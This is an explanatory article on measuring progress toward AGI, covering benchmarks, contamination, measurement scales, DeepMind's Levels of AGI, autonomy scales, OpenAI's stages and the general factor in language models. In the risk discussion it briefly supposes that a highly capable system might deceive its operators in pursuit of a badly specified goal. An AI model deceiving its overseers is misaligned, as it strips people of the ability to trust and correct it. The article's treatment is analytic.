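# Measuring Artificial General Intelligence: Leveled Scales, Objections to Them, and Alternatives

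## General intelligence, benchmarks and kinds of measurement scale

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess. Its exact meaning is disputed, and *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) compares nine attempts to define it. They range from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to the charter of the company OpenAI, which ties AGI to outperforming people at most economically valuable work. According to *Position*, the concept matters because many AI researchers and companies hold it as a goal, forecasts about labor and military power depend on it, and some people regard AGI as the point at which extreme risks begin. People therefore need a way to tell how close a system is to AGI. In September 2026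 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, so nobody could check the claim as stated.

Some proposals sort AI systems into a few ordered classes on the way to AGI. Whether such a leveled scale works depends on what a test score is evidence of and what arithmetic is valid on the resulting numbers, two questions that are older than these proposals.

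### Benchmarks and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots. It treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give a short answer to problems such as this one: a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so how much does she make a day? The metric is exact match, so a model gets the point only if it answers 18, however sensible its working.

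A score of 90 percent on such problems is hard to interpret without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, want the people to work under the same conditions as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and access to outside tools. The choice of group also matters, since five doctoral students and a thousand passers-by would support very different claims about "human level". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, therefore asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Only 32.4 percent of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their results with human performance.

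### Construct validity and contamination

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers cannot observe traits such as personality directly and tests only provide evidence about them. A benchmark can have high validity for one claim and doubtful validity for another. A model that fails a GSM8K problem may have misread the text, reasoned badly or made an arithmetic error, and the score does not distinguish these failures. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school math, but they are more cautious about treating it as a measure of "logical reasoning". Inferring "intelligence" from the score would need even more support.

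Their wider findings suggest that benchmark designers often do not justify such steps. Only 53.4 percent of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. Of the articles that defined the phenomenon they measured, nearly half addressed a concept whose definition is contested. The review covers papers from leading academic conferences, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which could be better or worse.

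Contamination is the presence of test items or their solutions in a system's training data. It can be accidental. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), text that a developer collects from the web may include the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its problems, or practice questions modeled on it. Some developers also include test items on purpose. Filters that look for exact copies miss paraphrases and translations.

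A contaminated score reflects recall as well as ability, so it can greatly overstate ability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a preprint from the groups Xinxu AI and GAIR, examined four base models (language models before the training that turns them into assistants) on 20 benchmarks. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with correct answers, that had not appeared in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced about 80 percent of the GSM8K test items in this way.

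The researchers then recomputed every score with the reproduced items marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. This adjustment is crude, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorized, and it may have memorized others that it never wrote out. ERNIE's last place is therefore no more reliable a measure of its ability than its first place was, but leaked items clearly contributed a good deal to the first-place result. The usual precaution is a held-out test, whose items the organizers keep private, and Burnell and colleagues recommend one for any measurement of progress towards AGI.

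### Stevens's four scales

Even when a test is valid and uncontaminated, it can be unclear what kind of measurement scale its scores form. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation could be measured. After seven years of debate, its 19 members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" meant. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens tried to resolve the disagreement by defining measurement, in the broadest sense, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. Different rules produce different kinds of scale, which he distinguished by which changes to the numerals preserve what they express.

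| Scale | Everyday example | What the numbers establish | Harmless changes | Suitable summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Football players' numbers | Same or different | Any renumbering that keeps different things different | Most common value (mode) |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Also: more or less | Any renumbering that keeps the order | Also: median, percentiles |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Also: equal differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Also: mean, standard deviation |
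| Ratio | Length | Also: equal ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Also: "twice as long", percentage variation |

Each scale supports everything that the scales above it in the table support, and something more. A geologist who finds that one mineral scratches another knows which is harder, but not by how much. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, also lets us compare differences. The readings 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit, so the two steps are equal on either thermometer. But 20 is twice 10, while 68 is not twice 50, so whether one temperature is "twice as hot" as another depends on where the scale puts its zero. Length has a true zero, so a plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimeters.

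Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, and added that they are meant to approximate interval scales. A later version of his table, from 1959 and reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, also lists raw test scores as ordinal. A raw score is a count of correct answers, and counts form a ratio scale, but 80 correct answers need not indicate twice as much ability as 40. If the last twenty questions on a test are far harder than the rest, going from 80 to 90 may take a much larger gain in ability than going from 40 to 50.

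### Why an average of ranks can mislead

Suppose an evaluator rates two systems on three abilities, using a scale with levels labeled 1, 2 and 3. System A reaches level 2 on all three abilities. System B reaches level 1 on two and level 3 on the third. The evaluator averages the levels and ranks A higher.

However, the labels show only the order of the levels, so 1, 2 and 10 would work equally well. They rank the three levels the same way. With these new labels, B comes out far ahead.

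| | Levels reached | Average with labels 1, 2, 3 | Average with labels 1, 2, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | middle, middle, middle | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| System B | bottom, bottom, top | 1.67 | 4.00 |

Neither system has changed. If *t* is the label of the top level, B's average is (1 + 1 + *t*)/3, which exceeds A's average of 2 when *t* is greater than 4. B therefore wins if the step from the middle to the top level counts for more than twice as much as the step from the bottom to the middle. Averaging the levels assumes an answer to whether it does, but an ordinal scale contains no information about the relative sizes of the steps. The median (the middle one of the three results) avoids this problem because A's median is the middle level and B's is the bottom level under any labels that keep the order. However, the median ignores how good B is at its best ability.

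Researchers have argued ever since about how strictly to follow such rules. Stevens conceded that psychologists often get fruitful results by averaging ordinal data, and warned only that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between ranks are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, go much further. They object mainly that a scale type depends on the question someone asks of the data, not on the data alone. They describe a reception where guests received consecutively numbered raffle tickets and correctly interpreted the winning number, 126, in three ways. One guest compared it with her own ticket to see whether she had won, which treats the number as a name. She then remarked that the room did not seem to hold 126 people, which treats it as a count. One of the two statisticians, holding ticket 56, concluded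 that he had arrived too early to win, which uses only the order.

They also recall a story by the statistician Frederic Lord about a professor accused of selling the freshman football team unusually low shirt numbers. Shirt numbers are a clear example of a nominal scale, yet averaging them is a sensible way to test the accusation. Many measurement theorists, however, hold that the type of scale limits which statistics are meaningful, and some regard meaningfulness as all or nothing.

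The two camps disagree less than they seem to about levels of AI capability. Velleman and Wilkinson would let an analyst compute any average, but they would then check whether the data can reasonably be expected to have the scale that the conclusion requires. An evaluator who averages levels would still need a reason to think the steps are roughly equal, and the whole result in the example above depends on that reason.

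### Percentiles

Some scales avoid arbitrary labels by comparing a system with people. A percentile is a rank within a chosen population, so a system at the 90th percentile does better than 90 percent of that population. The figure therefore depends on who is in the population. For example, if ten of 100 adults read French, a translation program might do better than the 90 who don't and five of the ten who do. The program would be at the 95th percentile of all 100 adults but at the 50th percentile of those who read French.

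Two Google DeepMind papers propose comparing AI systems with different groups of adults. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question, so they would compare a system's English writing with that of literate, fluent speakers. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whatever their particular skills. Both choices are defensible, but a percentile from one does not translate into a percentile from the other.

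Percentiles, like other ordinal scales, also show order but not the size of the differences. In a marathon, the runners in 500th and 501st place may finish a second apart, while the winner finishes minutes ahead of the runner-up. Likewise, moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile may not represent the same gain in ability as moving from the 89th to the 99th. Sample size limits precision further. In a baseline of 20 people, each person accounts for five percentile points, which is too coarse to distinguish the 96th percentile from the 99th.

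Leveled scales for AGI, the best known of which is Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, face three main objections. First, there may be no single way to rank systems with different strengths, unless a general factor (one statistical dimension behind much of the correlation between different tests) turns out to provide one. Second, a level combines depth (how well a system does a given task) with breadth (the range of tasks on which it reaches a stated standard), so very different systems can end up at the same level. Third, where a level depends on benchmark scores, developers have a reason to raise the scores in ways that do little to improve the underlying ability.

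## Levels of AGI and how a system is assigned one

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework first appeared as a preprint in November 2023. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, and revised the text in September 2025. They compared nine definitions of AGI, drew from them six principles that any such definition should satisfy, and designed the levels to fit those principles.

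### The six principles

A definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness, so nobody could tell whether a system met a definition that required it. A definition should also concern what a system could do, not whether it has been deployed. If AGI meant replacing a certain share of human labor, a system that could do the work would not count as AGI while the law kept employers from using it.

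Morris and colleagues argue that both generality and performance should count in defining AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that chatbots such as ChatGPT were already AGI, because they could discuss a wide range of topics, carry out many kinds of task and work in several languages. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial, but they reply that a model whose code or math is not reliably correct does not yet perform well enough.

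The tasks should be cognitive and metacognitive, not physical. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask a person for help. DeepMind holds that a robot body would make a system more general but that AGI does not require one. By contrast, Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about current AI, had proposed five tests of AGI, one of which was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. The tasks should also have ecological validity, which means they resemble things people value doing in real life, even if such tasks are harder to score automatically.

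Finally, a definition should describe a path to AGI instead of a single endpoint. Morris and colleagues modeled this on the driving-automation levels from SAE International, an engineering body, and they credit those levels with clarifying discussions of policy and progress.

### The grid and its thresholds

The framework is a grid with levels of performance as rows and two columns, one for narrow systems and one for general systems. Narrow systems handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones.

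| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini (all as of 2023) |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
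| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None (this cell is artificial superintelligence) |

Level 4 was originally "Virtuoso", and older summaries still use that name. Morris and colleagues now prefer "Exceptional" because they think it describes the level better.

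Level 1 (Emerging) compares a system with an unskilled person, Levels 2 to 4 with adults who have the skill in question, and Level 5 with everyone. Because the comparison group changes after Level 1, a system could improve a great deal and still be Emerging. A program that translates French slightly better than someone who has never studied the language is Emerging, and so is one that falls just short of the median French speaker.

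A system at the top level, Superhuman (Level 5), only has to outperform all humans, so it may qualify with tasks that no human can do. Morris and colleagues suggest decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals as possible examples. A general system at Level 5 might then do a wider range of tasks than systems at lower levels, as well as perform better on the same ones.

### How the chatbots of 2023 came out as Emerging

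Morris and colleagues apply the grid to the leading language models of September 2023, such as ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2. An evaluator chooses the column first, and these models belong under General because they could attempt a wide range of non-physical tasks.

The evaluator then rates performance on each task against people who have the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues considered the models Competent at writing short essays and at simple coding, meaning at least as good as the median adult who can do these things. They considered the models only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and tasks that require factual accuracy.

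The last step is to find the highest level that the system reaches on most tasks. The models reached Emerging on most tasks but Competent on too few, so their overall rating was Level 1 General AI, or "Emerging AGI". They would move up to Competent AGI once they reached Competent on a broader set of tasks.

The grid also lists leading language models under Competent Narrow AI, for the subset of tasks they do well. Morris and colleagues want developers to report this mixture of levels in a model's documentation. The double entry is easy to misread. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the framework as placing current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and at no level of genuine AGI, although the grid puts the same chatbots under Emerging AGI. The level names may add to the confusion, since "Emerging AGI" sounds like a kind of AGI, but Morris and colleagues think that most earlier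 conceptions of AGI correspond best to Competent AGI, one level higher.

All of these ratings are expert judgments. Morris and colleagues did not test the chatbots against a sample of adults, and they call the placement of systems in the grid approximate. Their rating of DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, shows how loose such a judgment can be. They rate it Expert, a level that requires matching the 90th percentile of skilled adults, because it makes better images than most people can draw. But most people draw badly, so outperforming them does not put a system ahead of nine in ten competent illustrators.

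DALL-E 2's rating also depends on whose use of the system counts. Morris and colleagues suggest that it may be only Competent in practice, since most users cannot write prompts that bring out its best work. Their principle about potential supports the higher rating, but their principle about ecological validity supports the lower one, because they take it to mean that benchmarks should approximate performance in actual use. They do not say which rating to use when the two principles conflict.

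### What Morris and colleagues leave open

The ratings have to rest on judgment because the framework has no benchmark. Morris and colleagues decline to propose one, saying the work is immensely complex and should involve many organizations and disciplines. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated, namely which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions. The Levels of AGI settle the choice of humans fairly well, but Morris and colleagues acknowledge that most of the rest remains open.

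"Levels of AGI" does not specify which tasks a system should be tested on. It says the tasks should cover language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social abilities, creativity and the learning of new skills, and should include open-ended tasks that need human judges. Because no list could be complete, it proposes a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks.

Morris and colleagues also do not specify the share of tasks that a system must pass. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100 percent, since individual people have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. But they also write that, for practical purposes, one can credit a system with a level if it passes the majority of the benchmark at that level. These standards differ, since a system that is Competent on 60 tasks out of 100 has passed a majority but not a very high percentage. Morris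 and colleagues say that showing a system has *not* reached a level only requires finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. But if some failures are acceptable, an evaluator needs to know how many.

Morris and colleagues raise the possibility that metacognitive tasks could be compulsory. They call the ability to learn new skills essential to generality, because developers cannot prepare a system for every use in advance. If a test of this ability were compulsory, a system that failed it could not be rated Competent AGI, however well it did on other tasks. The system could make up for that failure by passing other tasks if its rating depended only on the share of tasks passed.

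The conditions of the comparison are unsettled too, especially whether the people may use tools. Morris and colleagues think the answer may vary by task. For example, the most informative way to decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough would be to compare it with drivers who have modern safety aids, because it would replace those drivers.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticized the division of systems into only two categories, narrow and general, and proposed five degrees of generality based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how diverse they are. This would distinguish a system with a dozen skills from one with thousands, but someone would still have to decide where each degree begins.

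*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) uses numerical thresholds to define five levels, from fixed automation (AAI-0) to "Full AGI" (AAI-4). A system needs a generality score of at least 0.3 for AAI-2, 0.5 for AAI-3 and 0.9 for AAI-4, along with minimum scores for autonomy and other properties. Two evaluators with the same measurements should therefore assign a system the same level, which the DeepMind grid does not guarantee. However, the thresholds are defaults that particular fields may tighten, and the choice of 0.5 rather than 0.6, for example, still needs a justification.

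### Autonomy as a separate scale

The Kardashev-style scale counts autonomy towards a system's level. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, which describes how a person and an AI system divide the work. They also estimate what capability would make each arrangement likely to succeed.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Capability likely to make it workable |
|---|---|---|---|
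| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1: Tool | The human controls the task and automates small parts | Using a grammar checker | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work when a human asks | Having a model summarize documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI coordinate as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
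| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the human guides it or does subtasks | Using AI to advance scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

"Expert" means the 90th percentile on the grid, while on the autonomy scale it means an AI system that takes the lead.

In this account, greater capability allows more autonomy but does not require it. Even if fully self-driving cars were common, a learner might need an ordinary car to take a driving test, an enthusiast might prefer one, and bad weather might make the sensors unreliable. A developer could likewise build an AGI and decide not to let it act alone.

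Later work separates the two scales more sharply. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the role of the user, and treats autonomy as a design decision. In its running example, an agent moves through all five levels while its model, tools and request stay the same and only the user's involvement changes. A developer can therefore give a lot of autonomy to a system far below Exceptional AGI, although the system may not use it well. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework from a large company, applies the same distinction to the company's internal reviews. Reviewers rate an agent's capability on one five-level scale and its allowed autonomy on another, and the capability rating informs the autonomy rating but does not determine it.

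### What other leveled schemes put in order

OpenAI's best-known scale combines several of these things in one sequence. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, OpenAI showed the scale to its staff on July 9, 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists five stages from the document that Bloomberg reproduced:

1. Chatbots, which use conversational language.
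2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organization.

Quartz reports that a Reasoner would match a person with a doctorate but no access to tools, and that an Agent would act on a user's behalf for several days. At the time, OpenAI placed itself at the first stage, close to the second.

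Reasoners are more capable than Chatbots, while Agents differ from Reasoners mainly in autonomy, as they work for days without close direction. Innovators are defined by what they contribute, and Organizations by the role they fill. A system can reach these stages out of order. AlphaFold has aided scientific discovery but cannot hold a conversation, so it arguably qualifies as an Innovator (stage 4) without qualifying as a Chatbot (stage 1). The list makes more sense as a forecast of the order in which OpenAI's general-purpose systems would gain new uses than as a measure of their intelligence.

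It is also unclear where AGI belongs on OpenAI's scale. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, raised this question and pointed to the company's definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work. An AI system that could do the work of a whole organization might meet that definition, but an Agent or an Innovator might meet it earlier. The reported descriptions of the levels include no tests or percentiles that would settle the question.

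Feng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We From AGI*, say that Morris and colleagues' principles inspired their scale, but it is rather different and has three levels. Embryonic AGI matches or beats humans on particular benchmark tasks, and they put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at this level. Superhuman AGI can fully replace humans in real-world tasks without human intervention. Ultimate AGI can improve itself without human help, though they concede that it may be unattainable.

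Besides capability, their criteria include fast and stable service to users, efficient use of data and power, empathy, and alignment with the goals of users and society. These criteria suit a roadmap, since a useful product needs all of them, but they make the scale harder to interpret as a measure of intelligence. A highly capable model could miss the second level by using too much electricity. The scale also departs from two of the principles that inspired it. It requires readiness to deploy at the second level, where Morris and colleagues require only potential, and it suggests that Ultimate AGI might have a spark of self-consciousness, which they exclude because it concerns process rather than capability.

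### The case for levels

Levels can make a dispute over whether AGI exists more specific. On the DeepMind grid, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived in 2023 becomes a claim about Emerging AGI. OpenAI's charter definition fits Exceptional AGI better, while earlier definitions by the researchers Shane Legg and Murray Shanahan fit Competent AGI. Two people could agree about everything ChatGPT could do and still disagree about whether it was AGI, and they could use the levels to see why. Levels can help in this way without a finished benchmark, but only if people use the terms in the same way, which they often don't. For example, "Superhuman" means outperforming every human in one scheme and replacing human workers in another.

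Levels also describe progress before and after the point that anyone chooses to call AGI. If policymakers plan around a single endpoint, they may wait too long to prepare for anything else. A series of levels gives them several occasions to ask what has changed. Morris and colleagues warn that progress between levels may be uneven, and that a system that learns how to acquire new skills might reach the next level much faster.

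The third argument is that levels help people anticipate risks. Below Expert AGI, Morris and colleagues expect most risks to come from human actions, such as accidental or malicious misuse. At Expert AGI, they expect mass job displacement to become a concern and errors in carrying out tasks to become less of one. They associate the most extreme risks with Exceptional AGI and superintelligence, since a system that can outperform its operators at most things might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal.

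This argument has less support than the other two. The pairings of levels and risks are informed guesses, and Morris and colleagues call for a more complete analysis. They also point out that the order in which a system acquires its skills matters, since a system that masters chemical engineering before it can reason well about ethics may be dangerous while its overall level is still low. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which appeared around the same time as the DeepMind framework, defines its levels by specific dangerous capabilities and attaches safeguards to each. Morris and colleagues suggest including tests for those capabilities in a future AGI benchmark. That would connect their levels to particular safeguards, but the choice of safeguards would depend mostly on the capability tests, and a developer could act on the results without knowing the system's overall level.

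### Where the models of 2026 stand

Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI appears to have published an official level for any 2026 model on these scales. The September 2025 revision of the DeepMind paper still lists the general systems of 2023 under Emerging AGI and describes Competent AGI as not yet achieved. This does not seem to be a fresh assessment, because the revised text still dates its discussion of chatbots to September 2023 and its grid places no general system released after that year. Benjamin Todd nonetheless takes it as a sign, in *Do we already have AGI?*, that AI had not progressed beyond Emerging by 2025.

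DeepMind's 2026 publications do not assign a level to a real system. Burnell and colleagues call the Levels of AGI a first step and illustrate their own method with hypothetical systems. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares a real model, Gemini 3 Pro, with people on two benchmarks, but only to illustrate a method. The model scored 2.29 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 0.47 above it on a set of visual puzzles. If human scores follow a normal distribution, those results are near the 99th and 68th percentiles. They might support a rating for each task, but results on two tasks are weak evidence of performance on most cognitive tasks.

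Unofficial verdicts conflict. Todd argued in 2026 that the models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.6, fell short of Competent AGI because they were worse than almost all people at projects lasting more than a couple of days and at learning from long experience. That assessment predates OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other newer models. After Astra's release, the consultancy Forrester announced in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that "competent AGI" was arriving, but on its own four-stage scale. Forrester uses the term for AGI that works within a specific domain under close supervision, while DeepMind requires a system to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, so a system could fit Forrester's description and still be well short of DeepMind's Level 2.

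## Order: whether systems with different strengths can be ranked

A scale with ordered levels assumes that general intelligence itself has an order. The first objection to leveled scales denies this, and the argument for it has three premises:

1. General intelligence consists of several abilities.
2. Systems differ in which of these abilities they have.
3. No way of weighting the abilities against each other is privileged.

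If all three are true, there is no fact about which is higher for many pairs of systems. One system may be better at mathematics and another at learning from experience, and nothing determines how much of one ability makes up for a lack of the other.

Google DeepMind's researchers accept the first premise. Burnell and colleagues say the Levels of AGI treat intelligence as multidimensional, and they divide it into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. Some evidence also supports the second. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute compiled published benchmark scores for *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* and found a correlation of only 0.04 between models' scores on HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. Few models had scores on both tests, so the figure is rough, but among those that did, coding scores barely predicted general knowledge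 scores.

The third premise is the most contestable. In their 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues describe three kinds of list an evaluator could use: cognitive abilities, practical skills, and the tasks people actually use AI for. Leading cognitive frameworks have about ten to twenty top-level categories, while one catalog of work activities has 232 and a European catalog of skills has about 14,000. An evaluator who counts every item once is still choosing weights, because a list with forty clerical skills and two musical ones makes clerical work count twenty times as much as music. The weights could instead come from economic value, but Morris and colleagues point out that a task's value varies with time and place, and that advanced AI will probably change it.

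Still, some weightings may be unreasonable even if no single one is correct. Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in visual reasoning, while system B scores 60 in both, and the scores form an interval scale, so that averaging them makes sense. A has the higher weighted average whenever mathematics gets more than 40 percent of the weight. People who agree that mathematics deserves at least half the weight will all rank A first, even if they disagree about the exact figure. The number of pairs that can't be ranked therefore depends on how much reasonable weightings differ.

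### Dominance

Some pairs of systems can be ranked without choosing weights. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. The dominant system then ranks higher under any weighting that gives every ability a positive weight.

Dominance produces a partial order, which ranks some pairs of systems but not others. In the worked example from Morris and colleagues' jaggedness paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and 41 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 and 75 percent, so it dominates the older model on these two tests. A third system scoring 14.5 and 50 percent would also dominate Gemini 2.5 Pro, but neither it nor Gemini 3 Pro would dominate the other.

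Dominance is rare if there are many independent abilities. If two systems are chosen at random and there are no ties, the first has a one-in-two chance of being better on each ability. With *k* abilities, it is better on all of them with probability (1/2)^*k*. The second system has the same chance, so one dominates the other with probability 2 × (1/2)^*k*, or 2^(1−*k*). For ten abilities, that is 1 in 512, about 0.2 percent.

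Correlation between abilities makes dominance much more common. If abilities are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the first system's lead on ability *i* behaves like *Z*ᵢ − *Z*₀, where *Z*₀, *Z*₁, ..., *Z*ₖ are independent draws from one normal distribution and *Z*₀ is common to all the leads. The first system leads on everything exactly when *Z*₀ is the smallest of the *k* + 1 draws, which has probability 1/(*k* + 1). It trails on everything when *Z*₀ is the largest, which is equally likely. One system therefore dominates the other with probability 2/(*k* + 1), or about 18 percent for ten abilities. The last column below gives numerical results for a correlation of 0.8, with the other assumptions unchanged.

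| Number of abilities | Chance of dominance if independent | With correlations of 0.5 | With correlations of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 69% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% | 58% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% | 46% |

Correlation between abilities weakens the objection considerably, but even correlations of 0.8 leave more than half of all pairs of systems unranked on ten abilities. The result also depends on how finely the list divides abilities, because adding an ability can stop one system from dominating another but, ties aside, cannot make one dominate.

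### The general factor

People have different strengths too, yet psychologists speak of general intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on other kinds. He proposed that a single underlying variable, *g*, accounts for this pattern. If AI systems have a similar general factor, an evaluator could rank them by it and treat their particular strengths as minor deviations.

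Analysts often look for such a factor with principal component analysis. They rescale every test so that its scores have the same mean and spread. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most across test-takers, and they calculate its share of the total variance. If every pair of *K* tests has the same positive correlation *r*, this share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*. The share is 20 percent for five unrelated tests, 60 percent for five tests with correlations of 0.5, and 100 percent for five perfectly correlated tests. According to Krakauer, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in people's scores.

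Krakauer cites research on test batteries that psychologists had built independently to measure seemingly different abilities. The general factors these batteries yielded in humans correlated with one another above 0.95. This bears directly on the third premise, because if any broad set of tests produces nearly the same ranking, the choice of tests and their exact weights matter little.

Several researchers have found a strong general factor in language models. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that a general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance. Omega hierarchical, which estimates how much of the variation in a total score comes from the general factor, was 0.94 for the models, compared with typical values in the mid to high 0.80s for human intelligence tests.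 *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a more recent analysis with similar results. Krakauer found that the general factor accounted for a larger share of the variance than in any of these other studies.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
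| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The shares are only roughly comparable because the three analyses use different statistical methods, but in all three, language models look more one-dimensional than people.

### Similar tests and later models

The general factor may be strong partly because the benchmarks resemble each other, and Ilić and Gignac consider it plausible that this inflated the factor somewhat in their study. They declined to call it "artificial general intelligence", partly because they would expect AGI to improve results on both verbal and spatial tests. They prefer the term "general achievement", which is closer to acquired knowledge than to the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In the 2026 analysis, every benchmark had a loading (its correlation with the factor) above 0.76. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* presents this as strong evidence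 of a general capability, but also as a limitation of current evaluation, because many benchmarks measure the same thing.

This weakens the reply to the objection, because a factor shared by tests of knowledge, mathematics and code may not extend to memory over long periods or to social understanding. Abilities that nobody tests also cannot lower the share of the variance that the factor explains.

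Benchmark scores also correlate because later models are better at almost everything. If an analyst pools models from several years, mathematics and coding scores will correlate even if they are unrelated among models released at the same time. Similarly, children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age.

Krakauer tested whether progress over time explained the general factor by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyzing how far each model fell above or below it. Release date accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variance, depending on the benchmark. After he removed the trend, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, with every correlation still positive. The general factor is therefore more than a side effect of progress, although a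 straight line may not remove the whole trend if progress speeds up or comes in jumps.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer also argues that the general factor rose and then fell. He divided the models into four periods and analyzed the same four benchmarks in each.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
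| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

On his account, developers at first all built larger models and trained them on more data, so their models improved at everything together. They then began to specialize, for example by training models to reason at length before answering.

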